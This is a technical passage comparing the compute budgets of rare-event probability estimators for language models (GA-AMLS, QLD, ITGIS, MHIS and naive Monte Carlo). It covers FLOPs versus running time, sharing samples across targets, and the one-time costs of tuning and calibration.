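GA-AMLS shares QLD's starting point, a pool of 65,536 stored activations for each model and distribution. It takes the activations one stage earlier, before the final normalization, and whitens them. For each target it then does the following:

1. Draw 2,000 activations from the pool, called particles, and score each by the target's logit minus the largest other logit. The rare event is a score of zero or more.
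2. Set a threshold partway up the current scores and record the fraction of particles that reach it.
3. Discard the particles below the threshold and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move every particle through 900 small random steps, which spread the copies out. A fitted distribution guides the steps, so that particles stay near typical activations, and a particle rejects any step that would take it below the threshold.
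5. Return to step 2 with a higher threshold, and stop when the threshold reaches zero. The estimate is the product of the recorded fractions.

This replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. If 40% of the particles survive each round, reaching a probability of 10^-7 takes about 18 rounds, because 0.4^18 is roughly 10^-7.

None of these steps runs the model's layers. Scoring a proposed position takes only the final normalization and the unembedding, since the activation replaces all the earlier computation. GA-AMLS therefore makes the same number of model calls as QLD, 65,536 for the pool and none for any target. Parulekar and Liu correctly present the absence of full backward passes as an advantage over importance sampling, but each score still takes about 5 × 10^7 FLOPs, a seventh of a pass through the 2-layer model.

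The published total of 2.67 × 10^15 FLOPs covers about 53 million scores per target, or about 30 rounds with 2,000 particles and 900 steps (computed here). A typical target should take only about 18 rounds, because the written algorithm sets the threshold at the 0.6 quantile, which keeps 40% of the particles each round. If the program instead kept 60%, a target at 10^-7 would need 32 rounds, which fits the total much better. Scoring each proposal more than once would also explain the difference. Anyone planning a run should check the code, since this could change the compute needed by a factor of 1.7.

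Across the three models, GA-AMLS takes 800 to 1,000 times as many FLOPs per target as QLD. Some of that gap may come from running GA-AMLS for more steps than it needs. Parulekar and Liu measured how quickly a particle's score stops depending on its earlier values, and found autocorrelation times of about 9 to 13 steps in the runs they show. Each round runs for 900 steps, about 70 to 100 times as long.

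Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) warn in *The Efficiency Misnomer* against claiming large savings over a method that nobody has tuned for efficiency, and the warning applies here. A run with 200 steps per round would take less than a quarter of the FLOPs. It is unclear whether it would be as accurate, partly because the program uses the first 126 steps of each round to adjust the step size.

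The testbed also inflates GA-AMLS's compute relative to running the model, because the model's vocabulary is so large for its two layers. On the 7-billion-parameter model imagined earlier, 53 million scores would take as many FLOPs as about 140,000 forward passes, or roughly twice the compute used for the pool (computed here). On the 2-layer model, the same number of scores takes as many FLOPs as 7.6 million forward passes. But the larger model's activations have eight times as many dimensions, so the particles might need more steps.

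### The same FLOPs spent on naive Monte Carlo

Those 7.6 million forward passes could go to plain random sampling instead. The expected number of hits would then be as follows (computed here):

| True probability | Expected hits | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 76 | over 99.9% |
| 10^-6 | 7.6 | 99.95% |
| 10^-7 | 0.76 | 53% |
| 10^-8 | 0.076 | 7.3% |
| 10^-9 | 0.0076 | 0.8% |

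With the same number of FLOPs as GA-AMLS, naive sampling would work well at the upper end of the range. For a probability of 10^-5, its standard error would be about 11% of the true value.

Published losses allow a rough comparison. Parulekar and Liu group the targets by how often each appeared in the 2^32 ground-truth samples. On the 2-layer model, 516 of the 1,951 targets appeared at least 2,000 times, a probability of about 4.7 × 10^-7 or more. On these targets, GA-AMLS has an average loss of 89.2 and QLD has 14.9 under the paper's near-symmetric scoring rule.

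Naive Monte Carlo with 7.6 million samples would average between 3.5 and 76 hits on each target. Its main risk is getting no hits, in which case the rule gives a loss of about 2√(p/ε) − 4, where p is the true probability and ε = 3.5 × 10^-12 is a constant that keeps the loss finite. If the targets are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, about 0.2% of them would get no hits, with a loss of roughly 800 each. These misses add 1.7 to the average loss and ordinary sampling noise adds less than 0.1, which brings the average to about 1.8 (computed here).

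On the most common quarter of the targets, naive sampling would beat both activation methods at GA-AMLS's budget. On rarer targets it would do much worse than GA-AMLS. At a probability of 10^-8, for example, 93% of naive sampling's estimates would be zero, each with a loss of about 103, while GA-AMLS has an average loss of 17 on targets in that region. GA-AMLS is worth its compute on the rare targets, and a practitioner could avoid most of that compute on the common ones by sampling first.

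### From operations to seconds

The four methods rank in the same order by running time as by FLOPs, but the gaps between them are very different. ITGIS has 7 times QLD's published FLOPs but takes 54 times as long, while GA-AMLS has 116 times ITGIS's published FLOPs but takes under 6 times as long. The times are medians. Those for QLD and GA-AMLS come from a study that repeated each estimate five times on 264 targets, and those for the importance samplers come from the single benchmark runs.

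Dividing FLOPs by seconds gives the rate at which each method got through its listed arithmetic (computed here):

| Method | Rounds that must run in sequence | Handled together in each round | Time per round | FLOPs per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | about 27,000 | 2,000 particles | 15 ms | 6.5 × 10^12 |
| QLD | 200 or more, for the direction only | 65,536 vectors in the main step | – | 2.5 × 10^12 |
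| MHIS | 3,072 | 32 inputs | 43 ms | 5.2 × 10^11 |
| ITGIS | 256 | 256 inputs | 281 ms | 3.2 × 10^11 |

With its backward passes included, ITGIS's rate rises to between 6.4 and 9.6 × 10^11, still well below those of the activation methods.

Disagreements of this kind are common. Dehghani and colleagues point out that a FLOP count doesn't reflect how much of the work can run in parallel or how long memory access takes. In one experiment, they enlarged an image model either by adding layers, which must run one after another, or by widening the existing layers. Which option looked better depended on the efficiency measure. *The Framework Tax* (2023) likewise finds that FLOPs often fail to predict the real efficiency of language model inference.

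GA-AMLS runs through its FLOPs twelve times as fast as MHIS, even though it has nearly nine times as many rounds in sequence. Many sequential rounds need not be slow if each one contains enough work. A round of GA-AMLS is mostly one large matrix multiplication with about 10^11 operations, which suits a GPU well. A round of MHIS has 2.2 × 10^10 operations spread over many smaller multiplications, and its 32 walks give the GPU only 32 inputs to work on at a time.

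Launching each operation on the GPU also takes time. *Dalek* (2025), which describes an experimental computer cluster, reports a launch latency of about 5 microseconds on an RTX 4090, a fast consumer GPU, and about 90 microseconds on an Intel Arc 770. If a round of MHIS needs 200 separate launches, they add about 1 millisecond at the lower figure, compared with the 43 milliseconds that the measured round took.

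Reading the model's weights doesn't explain the delay either. In the roofline calculation, the number of operations per byte of 16-bit weights is about equal to the number of tokens processed together. MHIS processes 32 × 29, or 928, tokens together, and memory reads would limit the hypothetical GPU's speed only below 20.

If all the methods ran on the same GPU, a round of MHIS should take about 3 milliseconds and a batch of ITGIS about 27 at the rate GA-AMLS achieved. Both took roughly ten times longer. A likely reason is that the programs did much more arithmetic than the table lists. The wasteful version of ITGIS described earlier uses about 9.7 × 10^9 FLOPs per input on this model. If both methods used that many, ITGIS would have run at 8.8 × 10^12 FLOPs per second and MHIS at 7.2 × 10^12, close to GA-AMLS's 6.5 × 10^12 (computed here).

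The match doesn't prove that the programs were wasteful in this way, but a few minutes with a profiler, which records the operations a program runs, would show whether they were. If so, much of the importance samplers' running time is avoidable, and the two methods could run faster than the published times.

QLD has a smaller gap. At GA-AMLS's rate, its FLOPs would take 0.5 seconds instead of 1.33. The search for the direction uses only 0.3% of QLD's FLOPs, but its 200 or more small steps have to run in order. At 4 milliseconds each, they would account for the remaining 0.8 seconds. Moving the logits in and out of memory may also contribute.

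The time per target also depends on how many targets run together. Dehghani and colleagues distinguish latency, the wait for one result, from throughput, the number of results per second. MHIS could run its 32 walks for all 256 targets in parallel, with 8,192 inputs in each round. The FLOPs would stay the same, but the 256 targets would need 3,072 sequential rounds instead of 786,432. GA-AMLS would gain less, since its rounds are already large.

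No standard formula converts FLOPs into seconds. In *FLOPs vs Real Work*, Barba Roque and Cruz (2026) tested a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to image-processing layers on a laptop GPU. They refitted it on an RTX 4090 and confirmed that layers with equal FLOPs can take different times. But the times jumped and oscillated as the layers grew, and the formula generally underestimated them. Comparing methods in seconds therefore requires timing every method on the same machine.

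The choice of unit matters most for naive Monte Carlo, whose running time nobody has published for this testbed. With the FLOPs used for one GA-AMLS estimate, it could draw 7.6 million samples. In 408 seconds at the speed of the ITGIS program, about 910 inputs per second, it could draw only 371,000. The expected number of hits on a target with probability 10^-5 would fall from 76 to 3.7 (computed here). The true number is probably closer to 76, because naive sampling takes no gradients and can use batches as large as memory allows.

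## Sharing one set of samples among many targets

The published budget of 2^16 calls applies to each target separately, and most model-distribution pairs in the testbed have 256 targets. Some methods can estimate all 256 probabilities from one set of forward passes, while others need new passes for each target. Naive Monte Carlo can come out ahead of both importance samplers when the budget accounts for this difference.

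### Which samples can serve several targets

One forward pass on a random input gives the logits of all 48,262 tokens. It counts as a hit for the token with the largest logit and a miss for every other token, so 65,536 random inputs give a naive Monte Carlo estimate for the whole vocabulary. Similarly, one set of 2^32 inputs gives the ground-truth probability of every token. QLD and GLD can also share their samples, because a stored activation vector determines all the logits.

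ITGIS and MHIS build their input distributions around one target's logit, so the inputs they sample are of little use for most other targets. Each gradient also requires a backward pass from a single logit, so 256 targets need 256 backward passes even on the same input. Wu and Hilton therefore reused samples for QLD but not for ITGIS or MHIS.

The cost of estimating K targets is S + K × M, where S is the work that all the targets share and M is the work that a method repeats for each one. A per-target budget limits S + M, the cost of estimating one probability on its own. A pooled budget limits S + K × M, the cost of the whole set. The published settings, in forward-equivalents, are:

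| Method | Shared, S | Repeated for each target, M |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo, at the nominal budget | 65,536 | 0 |
| QLD and GLD | 65,536 | Only work on stored activations or logits |
| GA-AMLS | 65,536 | Only work on activations |
| ITGIS | 0 | 65,536 × (1 + b) |
| MHIS | 0 | 98,304 × (1 + b) |

ITGIS could share its first batch of samples across all 256 runs, because it draws that batch from the original distribution, before any gradient has changed it. This would save less than 0.4% of its forward passes (computed here).

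### A pooled budget of 2^16 for 256 targets

If each method gets 2^16 model calls for all 256 targets together, each importance sampler has 256 calls per target. If the budget also counts backward passes, each sampler can process only 128 inputs per target at b = 1, or 85 at b = 2.

At its published batch size, ITGIS would run only one batch. That batch comes from the original distribution, so ITGIS would be equivalent to naive Monte Carlo with 256 samples. For a target with probability 10^-5, the expected number of hits would be 0.0026, compared with 0.66 for naive Monte Carlo, which can use all 65,536 samples for every target (computed here). Smaller batches, such as 16 batches of 16, would let ITGIS adapt its distribution, but the gradients would be much noisier.

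Dividing 256 steps among MHIS's 32 walks would give each walk 8 steps. The burn-in is 1,024 steps, so MHIS would have no samples to average. Each step changes at most one token, so after 8 steps at least 21 of the 29 tokens in a typical input would be unchanged. A single walk of 256 steps would propose about nine changes per position, which might be enough for some targets, but only with a far shorter burn-in than the published one.

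QLD would use the same pool as before, so its estimates would not change and its loss on the 1-layer model would stay at the published 1.70. ITGIS would return zero for nearly every target, and its loss would be about 2.49, the same as that of the best constant. The pooled budget would therefore reverse the published order of the two families.

Part of QLD's advantage comes from counting only model calls, which leaves out its other arithmetic. For 256 targets on the 2-layer model, that arithmetic, as published, takes about 37 times as many FLOPs as the pool's forward passes. Including it brings QLD's total to the equivalent of 2.5 million forward passes (computed here).

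QLD still beats naive Monte Carlo when the compute count includes the published amount of arithmetic. With 2.5 million shared samples, naive sampling would have an average loss of about 120 on the 2-layer model under the near-symmetric rule that Parulekar and Liu use, while QLD has 54. The naive sampling figure is calculated here from the number of targets that Parulekar and Liu list in each band of reference counts, assuming the targets are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each band.

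### Giving naive Monte Carlo the same total

The opposite approach is to keep the importance samplers' published settings and let naive Monte Carlo match their total. For 256 targets, ITGIS makes 256 × 2^16 = 2^24 model calls, or about 16.8 million. Naive sampling can spend 2^24 forward passes on one shared set of inputs. The relative error below is 1/√(Np), where N is the number of samples and p is the true probability (computed here):

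| True probability | Expected hits | Chance of at least one hit | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 168 | over 99.9% | 8% |
| 10^-6 | 17 | over 99.9% | 24% |
| 10^-7 | 1.7 | 81% | 77% |
| 10^-8 | 0.17 | 15% | 244% |
| 10^-9 | 0.02 | 1.7% | 772% |

Naive sampling now measures the upper part of the range well but can measure almost nothing at the bottom. Comparing it with the importance samplers requires summarizing its results as an average loss.

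The ground truth used 2^32 inputs, 256 times as many as this run, so a target's expected number of hits in this run is its ground-truth count divided by 256. On the 1-layer model, 499 of the 2,048 targets have ground-truth counts of at least 2,000 and would average about 8 hits or more. Another 1,053 have counts below 200 and would average less than one hit.

If the targets are again assumed to be spread evenly within each band, about 53% of them would get at least one hit, and their average Itakura–Saito loss would be about 0.19. The other 47% would all receive the same estimate, about 1.4 × 10^-8, and have an average loss of about 0.81. The overall average is 0.48. Like the earlier estimate for naive sampling, this assumes an ideally fitted curve, so the real loss would be somewhat higher.

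| Method, 1-layer model | Forward-equivalents for 256 targets | Itakura–Saito loss | Near-symmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo, shared samples | 17 million | 0.48 | 47 |
| ITGIS | 34–50 million | 1.37 | 225 |
| MHIS | 50–75 million | 1.55 | 456 |

The losses for ITGIS and MHIS are the published ones, and the other figures are computed here. Naive sampling has lower loss under both scoring rules and uses at most half the compute. If both methods made the same number of model calls, sharing the samples among about 20 targets, rather than all 256, would be enough for naive sampling to match ITGIS's Itakura–Saito loss. That number falls to about 10 if the count includes backward passes at b = 1.

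These averages could hide an advantage for importance sampling on the rarest targets, where naive sampling gives almost no information. Parulekar and Liu's scatterplots suggest that any advantage is inconsistent, since ITGIS and MHIS also often return zero for those targets.

GA-AMLS has the same difficulty, because it moves a new set of particles for every target. On the 2-layer model, each estimate uses as many FLOPs as 7.6 million forward passes, so 256 estimates use as many as 1.9 billion passes, or 45% of the compute used for the ground truth. With 1.9 billion samples shared among the targets, naive Monte Carlo would average 19 hits on a target with probability 10^-8 and 1.9 on one with probability 10^-9. Its near-symmetric loss would be below 1, compared with 51 for GA-AMLS (computed here).

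This result depends heavily on the size of the model. On the hypothetical 7-billion-parameter model, the same particle work for 256 targets would take the same FLOPs as only about 36 million forward passes. Naive sampling with that many passes would produce an expected 3.6 hits at a probability of 10^-7 and 0.04 at 10^-9, which leaves much more room for GA-AMLS to do better.

### Covering the whole vocabulary

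Someone who wants to know which tokens a model produces with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5 doesn't have a list of them to start from. Wu and Hilton identified theirs by computing the ground truth. A short random sample would rule out the common tokens, but it would leave tens of thousands unseen and wouldn't show which of those are rare and which are practically impossible.

Running ITGIS on every token takes 48,262 × 2^16, or about 3.2 billion, model calls, which is 74% of the 2^32 forward passes used for the ground truth. Counting backward passes raises this to 147% at b = 1 and 221% at b = 2 (computed here). ITGIS would then take more compute than the ground truth and give less accurate answers for most tokens in the testbed's range.

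The break-even number of targets, K, is where the two costs are equal:

K × 2^16 × (1 + b) = 2^32, so K = 65,536 / (1 + b)

If the budget counts only model calls, the break-even point is 65,536 targets, more than the vocabulary contains, so ITGIS always appears to use less compute than the ground truth. The break-even point falls to 32,768 at b = 1 and 21,845 at b = 2, both well below the vocabulary size. Whether running ITGIS on every token can save compute therefore depends on b. MHIS runs 50% more inputs, and its break-even points are 43,691 for model calls alone, 21,845 at b = 1 and 14,564 at b = 2 (computed here).

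A practitioner may be content with much less precision than the ground truth gives. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) puts the number of samples for reliably estimating an event near 10^-5 at around 10^6, which amounts to ten expected hits and a relative error of about 32%. By that standard, naive sampling with ITGIS's total compute becomes reliable at the following numbers of targets (computed here):

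| True probability | Model calls only | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| 10^-6 | 153 | 76 | 51 |
| 10^-7 | 1,526 | 763 | 509 |
| 10^-8 | 15,259 | 7,629 | 5,086 |
| 10^-9 | 152,588 | 76,294 | 50,863 |

Every entry in the last row is larger than the vocabulary. Sharing multiplies the number of samples by the number of targets, so it lowers the smallest measurable probability by only that factor. Even with ITGIS's total compute for the whole vocabulary at b = 2, naive sampling would run 9.5 billion inputs, and the expected number of hits on a target with probability 10^-12 would be only 0.01. Estimating probabilities far below 10^-9 still requires a method other than naive sampling, however many targets share the samples.

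### Sharing outside the testbed

Recent work on generated text also tends to compare compute one target at a time. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a copy of a language model to produce a chosen rare event more often, then sample from the copy and reweight the samples. For one family of events with probabilities between 10^-7 and 10^-9, they report an average efficiency gain of over 800 times compared with naive Monte Carlo, counting the compute used for training.

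Such a gain applies to one event at a time. If an investigator wanted the probabilities of 100 events under the same prompt, and each event needed its own altered copy, they could still estimate all 100 from one set of ordinary generations. A gain of 800 would then shrink to 8 (computed here), which would still favour the trained sampler.

In another case, there are enough targets for sharing to reverse the result. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often GPT-2 produces each of 7,647 phrases of 1 to 10 tokens. Its method computes the probability that a phrase starts at each position in the generated texts. For a phrase of L tokens, this takes L extra token evaluations per position, so the paper counts L + 1 units per text, compared with 1 for naive Monte Carlo.

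On this count, the new method needed at most 1.3% of naive Monte Carlo's compute to reach equal variance for half of the 3,700 phrases whose results were precise enough to keep. But naive sampling can count all 7,647 phrases in the same texts. The new method needs at least one extra evaluation per position for every phrase, so covering them all takes at least 7,648 units of compute per text, unless overlapping phrases share evaluations.

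Since the original compute count was at most 11 units, the change multiplies every compute ratio by at least 695. The median rises from 1.24% to at least 860%, and naive sampling would have the lower variance on at least half of those phrases (computed here). The new method keeps a clear advantage on long phrases. For phrases of seven tokens or more, naive sampling found no examples in 4 million texts, while the new method produced an estimate for every phrase.

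Importance sampling can share samples among targets when the targets are related. Re and colleagues also replicate an experiment that estimates the distribution of a readability score over stories from a small model. The sampler draws texts from several distributions, each tilted towards a different range of scores. It then reweights all 6.68 million texts together to estimate the probability of each of the 64 ranges. A text sampled for one range can help estimate neighbouring ranges because the targets are ordered along a single score.

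Single-token targets have no such order, but ITGIS could still reuse its samples. It draws input tokens independently, so it can calculate the probability of any input under each of the 256 final distributions. It could then pool the inputs from all the runs, count each as a hit for the token it produced, and weight that hit by the input's original probability divided by its average probability under those distributions.

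This would take no extra model calls, though it might help only targets that similar inputs produce, such as two spellings of the same word. It would be harder with MHIS, where the probability of an input is known only up to an unknown constant. The readability experiment avoids a similar problem by estimating the weights from the samples.

### Matching the budget to the purpose

A per-target budget is the right one for an audit of a single catastrophic behaviour. ARC describes a "catastrophe detector" that would judge whether a model's proposed action would cause large-scale harm, and it studies low probabilities partly because some behaviours would be unacceptable even once. In such an audit K is 1, so naive Monte Carlo has no other targets to share its samples with. The auditor has no use for the 48,261 other probabilities that the same samples could estimate.

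Several dangerous behaviours may count as one target if the question is how often any of them occurs. Combining rare events can make naive sampling practical. If 256 tokens have probabilities spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^-9 to 10^-5, the chance that the model outputs any one of them is about 2.8 × 10^-4. One run of 65,536 random inputs would produce about 18 hits and estimate the total to within about 23% (computed here), even though most of the individual tokens would never appear.

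A screen, which checks many behaviours for any that need attention, calls for a pooled budget and may need less precision than a measurement. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), which studies how often models reproduce their training text, notes that reliably estimating a small probability takes orders of magnitude more samples than detecting the event once. Naive sampling needs about 3/p samples for a 95% chance of at least one hit on an event of probability p, and 100/p for a relative error of 10%. With 2^24 shared passes, it would have at least a 95% chance of detecting each target whose probability is above about 1.8 × 10^-7, compared with 4.6 × 10^-5 for 2^16 passes (computed here).

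Running time also matters more in a screen. Screening the whole vocabulary on one input distribution would take about 18 hours with QLD, 40 days with ITGIS, 74 days with MHIS and 228 days with GA-AMLS (computed here from the published times per target for the 2-layer model). Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that the compute GA-AMLS needs may limit very large sweeps. A sensible screen could start with one pool of random inputs, use the hit counts for the common tokens, and apply QLD to the stored activations for the rest.

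The right budget for a benchmark depends on which of these uses it represents. Wu and Hilton's 256 targets are repeated trials that make the average loss more stable, and nobody needs to know the probabilities of those particular tokens, so a per-target budget fits. With a pooled budget, the winner would depend on how many trials the researchers ran. On the 1-layer model, naive Monte Carlo would do worse than ITGIS with 5 targets and better with 50. In a benchmark for screening, the number of targets should therefore match a realistic screen and be reported as part of the budget.

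Researchers can count a full pool toward each target's budget while reusing one pool to save compute, as Wu and Hilton did with QLD. However, the errors for different targets may then not be independent. A few unusual inputs in the pool can shift many of QLD's estimates at once, and averaging over 256 targets won't remove the effect. Parulekar and Liu repeated QLD five times per target and found very little variation, with a median standard deviation of at most 0.04 in the base-10 logarithm of the estimate. But if all five runs used the same cached activations, that figure measures only the variation from the random search for QLD's direction. Repeating QLD with five fresh pools would also measure the variation between pools. This would take 327,680 forward passes per model and distribution, about as many as five ITGIS estimates use.

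## Charging tuning, calibration and other one-time costs

The activation pool is not the only work that a method does once and then uses for many estimates. Tuning and calibration are also one-time costs, and most budgets leave them out. Dividing the cost of K estimates, given earlier as S + K × M, by K gives

cost per estimate = S/K + c

where c is the recurring cost, written M above, and S now includes every one-time cost. If method A has a higher one-time cost than method B but a lower recurring cost, A becomes cheaper once K is greater than (S_A − S_B) / (c_B − c_A).

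Leaving S out does little harm when K is large enough that S/K is small compared with c. It is also reasonable when someone has already spent S and the result carries over. Parulekar and Liu reused the settings that Wu and Hilton had tuned for ITGIS and MHIS, so the second comparison required no new tuning. The omission misleads readers who will have to spend S again for a new model or input distribution and will make only a few estimates with the result.

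A one-time computation that two methods share can't change which of them uses less compute, but it can greatly change the ratio between their totals. On the 2-layer model, GA-AMLS takes 800 times as many FLOPs per target as QLD if the count excludes building the activation pool that both use. If the pool has to be built for a single estimate, the ratio is about 100 (computed here).

### Tuning the importance samplers

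ITGIS and MHIS each have a temperature that controls how far the sampler moves away from the original input distribution. At a high temperature, the inputs stay close to ordinary ones and rarely produce the target output. Lowering the temperature produces the target more often, but a few of those samples can have most of the total importance weight, which makes the estimate erratic.

Wu and Hilton tried nine temperatures on 100 targets that were more common than those in the benchmark. They repeated this sweep for each model, distribution and sampler. They don't give the number of samples per trial, so anyone who needs the exact cost should check the code. If each trial used the full budget, the totals for ITGIS on one model and distribution were (computed here):

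| Work | Calculation | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature sweep | 9 × 100 × 65,536 | 5.9 × 10^7 |
| Benchmark estimates | 256 × 65,536 | 1.7 × 10^7 |

The sweep would then add 3.5 times the nominal budget to each target. The absolute increase is larger for methods that use gradients, because their trials need gradients too. At b = 1, compute per target would rise from 2 × 2^16 to 9 × 2^16 forward-equivalents for ITGIS, and from 3 × 2^16 to 13.5 × 2^16 for MHIS.

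How much this matters depends almost entirely on K:

| Targets that use the tuned temperature | Extra budgets per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 900 |
| 135 (*hex* on the 4-layer model) | 6.7 |
| 256 | 3.5 |
| 48,262 (the whole vocabulary) | 0.02 |

An auditor can ignore the compute spent on the temperature sweep when screening the whole vocabulary, but not when checking a single catastrophic output, unless a suitable temperature is already known. Tuning ITGIS and running it once takes 5.9 × 10^7 model calls. With the same number of calls, naive Monte Carlo would get an expected 5.9 hits on a target with probability 10^-7. It would have a 45% chance of at least one hit at 10^-8 and a 6% chance at 10^-9 (computed here). For a single target in the upper half of the probability range, naive Monte Carlo may therefore be the better use of the compute.

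The sweep also needs reference probabilities for the 100 tuning targets, which is one reason to tune on common ones. Parulekar and Liu tuned GA-AMLS on targets with probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-3, and point out that naive sampling can measure these on a modest budget. About 10^7 random inputs would give an expected 100 hits for a target at the bottom of that range. One such sample serves all 100 targets, so it would add 17% to the compute for a full-budget sweep (computed here).

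Tuning can take less compute. Trials of 2^13 samples would cut the sweep to 0.44 budgets per target at K = 256, though the best temperature for a short run may not be the best for a long one. A researcher could also run all nine temperatures on 20 targets and only the best three on the other 80, which takes 420 trials instead of 900. Or they could skip the sweep, use one temperature for every distribution, and use the saved compute for more samples. That last option would be a useful baseline for measuring how much tuning improves accuracy.

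The settings of GA-AMLS seem to carry over more easily. Parulekar and Liu ran it on only four of the eight distributions during development, and found that the same choices worked best across distributions and model sizes. Their sweep covered three rules for moving the particles and two families of fitted distribution, along with other settings. If they tried each of the six pairings once, on 100 targets in each of the four distributions, with the usual 2,000 particles, they would have made 2,400 runs. On the 2-layer model, these would use as much compute as about 1,500 benchmark estimates, because the tuning targets are more common and take fewer rounds. That is about 0.8 extra estimates for each of the 1,951 targets in all eight distributions (computed here).

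The multiple of 0.8 for GA-AMLS is smaller than the 3.5 for ITGIS, but it applies to a much larger budget. In FLOPs, 0.8 of a GA-AMLS estimate equals about 6 million forward passes, while tuning ITGIS takes about 460,000 forward-equivalents per target at b = 1.

### The curve fitted before scoring

The 2024 scores also required one-time compute to fit a curve. Wu and Hilton converted each raw estimate x to αx^β + γ, which kept estimates of zero from having infinite loss, and chose the three parameters to minimize the loss. They left each target out when fitting the curve that they applied to it, so a target's own reference probability never influenced its estimate.

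The other reference probabilities did influence it. Computing them took 2^32 forward passes for each model and distribution, which is 65,536 times one budget, or 256 budgets for each of the 256 targets. Charging these passes to the estimators would make every method's total compute about the same, so the comparison would be uninformative. It makes more sense to charge them to the benchmark, since scoring requires the ground truth anyway.

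But the fit still gives an estimator information that its compute budget doesn't count. The best constant guess, for example, scores 2.49 on the 1-layer model with no model calls, using only how common the other targets are. The fit can also remove a consistent bias. If a method's estimates were all exactly ten times too high, its raw loss would be 1.40, and the fit would reduce it to zero. The published scores therefore measure how well a method separates common targets from rare ones after the fit has used the true probabilities to correct its scale.

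Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have this correction in deployment, where finding the true probabilities is the problem to be solved. They also use the ground truth, but only to score the estimates and never to change them. One of their scoring rules is the Itakura–Saito loss with a tiny constant, 3.3 × 10^-13, added to keep it finite at zero. Under this rule, the unadjusted estimates on the 1-layer model rank very differently:

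| Method, 1-layer model | Wu and Hilton, with the fit | Parulekar and Liu, without it |
|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 83,800 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 312,000 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 7.87 |

Both importance samplers beat QLD with the fit, but QLD wins by a factor of more than 10,000 without it. The size of the factor means little because it depends on the added constant. One estimate of zero for a target with probability 10^-5 adds about 15,000 to the average over all 2,048 targets (computed here). The ranking is more robust, since QLD stayed ahead on all three models when Parulekar and Liu made the constant larger. They had also corrected the bug in QLD, so the two columns differ in more than the fit, but the bug can't explain why the importance samplers did so much worse without the fit.

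A user's choice between the columns depends on whether any calibration data would be available. One option is to fit the curve on common targets, whose probabilities take little compute to measure. This might correct a consistent bias if rare targets have the same bias, but it would handle zeros badly. Among targets with probabilities of at least 10^-5, the best replacement for a zero is also at least 10^-5. For a target at 10^-7, a replacement of 10^-5 is 100 times too high and gives a loss of 3.6, which is worse than the best constant's average (computed here).

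Another option is to calibrate on rare targets with much less precise reference values. The part of the Itakura–Saito loss that depends on the estimate q is p/q + ln q, which is linear in the true probability p. Replacing p with a noisy but unbiased hit rate therefore changes the expected loss of any given curve only by a constant, and targets with no hits can stay in the fit. With 2^24 shared forward passes, the targets between 10^-9 and 10^-8 would get about four hits in total, enough for a very rough correction. This would take one extra budget per target instead of 256 (computed here).

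Someone with enough compute to generate the calibration data may no longer need the estimator, at least on this testbed, except for targets too rare to appear in the data. By the earlier estimate, naive Monte Carlo with 2^24 shared passes would reach a loss of about 0.48 on the 1-layer model, given an equally well-fitted curve. This is lower than the loss of any of the methods being calibrated.

### The step allowance in tuning GA-AMLS

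A compute-accounting error can strengthen a result if it favors the losing method. When Parulekar and Liu tuned GA-AMLS, they gave the random walk twice as many steps as the gradient-based rules to make up for the compute spent on gradients. But gradients took almost no compute for the winning rule, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), so the random walk lost despite having a larger budget.

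The gradients are cheap because the fitted distribution is so simple. It treats the 512 whitened coordinates as independent and gives each one a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. For a coordinate with value u, the gradient of the log density is

−6u / (5 + u²)

which takes about four operations and doesn't involve the target's logit.

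MALA's lead was also fairly consistent. When Parulekar and Liu compared the best random-walk setting with the best MALA setting in each part of the sweep, the middle half of the loss ratios lay between 1.88 and 2.92.

If the random walk had won, the same mistake would have left the result unclear, since its extra steps might have explained the win. So when the amount of compute is uncertain, it is safer to make the assumption that hurts the expected winner. If that method still wins, there is no need to determine the exact amount.

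The third rule in the sweep was a version of MALA that also adapts the shape of its steps to the particle's position. If it stores that shape as a full 512 × 512 matrix, factorizing the matrix takes about 4.5 × 10^7 operations, nearly as many as scoring a proposal (computed here), so half the steps might have been a fair allowance for that version. Parulekar and Liu rejected the rule because its gains over MALA did not justify the extra computation.

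### A reversal in research on neural samplers

Scientists often need samples from a distribution whose density they can calculate only up to a constant factor. Traditionally, they use a random walk like the one MHIS uses. Parallel tempering, one of the strongest versions, runs several walks at once on copies of the distribution flattened by different amounts, and swaps their positions so that the walks don't get stuck in one region. It has to run again whenever someone needs more independent samples. A neural sampler is a network that learns to produce independent samples directly. It has a large S, for training, and a small c.

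Neural samplers that look like a clear improvement when judged by c alone can look much worse once training is counted. In *No Trick, No Treat*, He, Du and colleagues (2025) tested several neural samplers on a mixture of 40 Gaussian distributions and counted density evaluations, including those made during training. Their baseline was a diffusion model, a type of generative network, trained on samples from parallel tempering. Almost all the neural samplers needed several orders of magnitude more evaluations than parallel tempering.

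Producing more samples would not necessarily make up for this. The baseline also ends with a trained network that can generate independent samples, so its c is small too. If the two methods' recurring compute is similar, the one with the smaller S uses less total compute for every value of K.

Rissanen, OuYang and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Tempering Sampler with Diffusion*, tried to combine the two approaches. Their method runs parallel tempering only on the two most flattened copies of the distribution, where it works most easily. It trains a network on each, uses the pair to generate approximate samples for the next, less flattened copy, corrects those samples with a few more steps, and continues until it reaches the original distribution. They report the number of density evaluations for three test problems, including those used in training:

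| Method | 40 Gaussians, 2 dimensions | Many wells, 32 dimensions | 55 particles, 165 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six earlier neural samplers | 6.6 × 10^6 to 5.0 × 10^10 | 1.1 × 10^9 to 1.8 × 10^10 | 6.4 × 10^9 or more |
| Parallel tempering, then a diffusion model | 1.2 × 10^6 | 8.0 × 10^6 | 1.65 × 10^5 |
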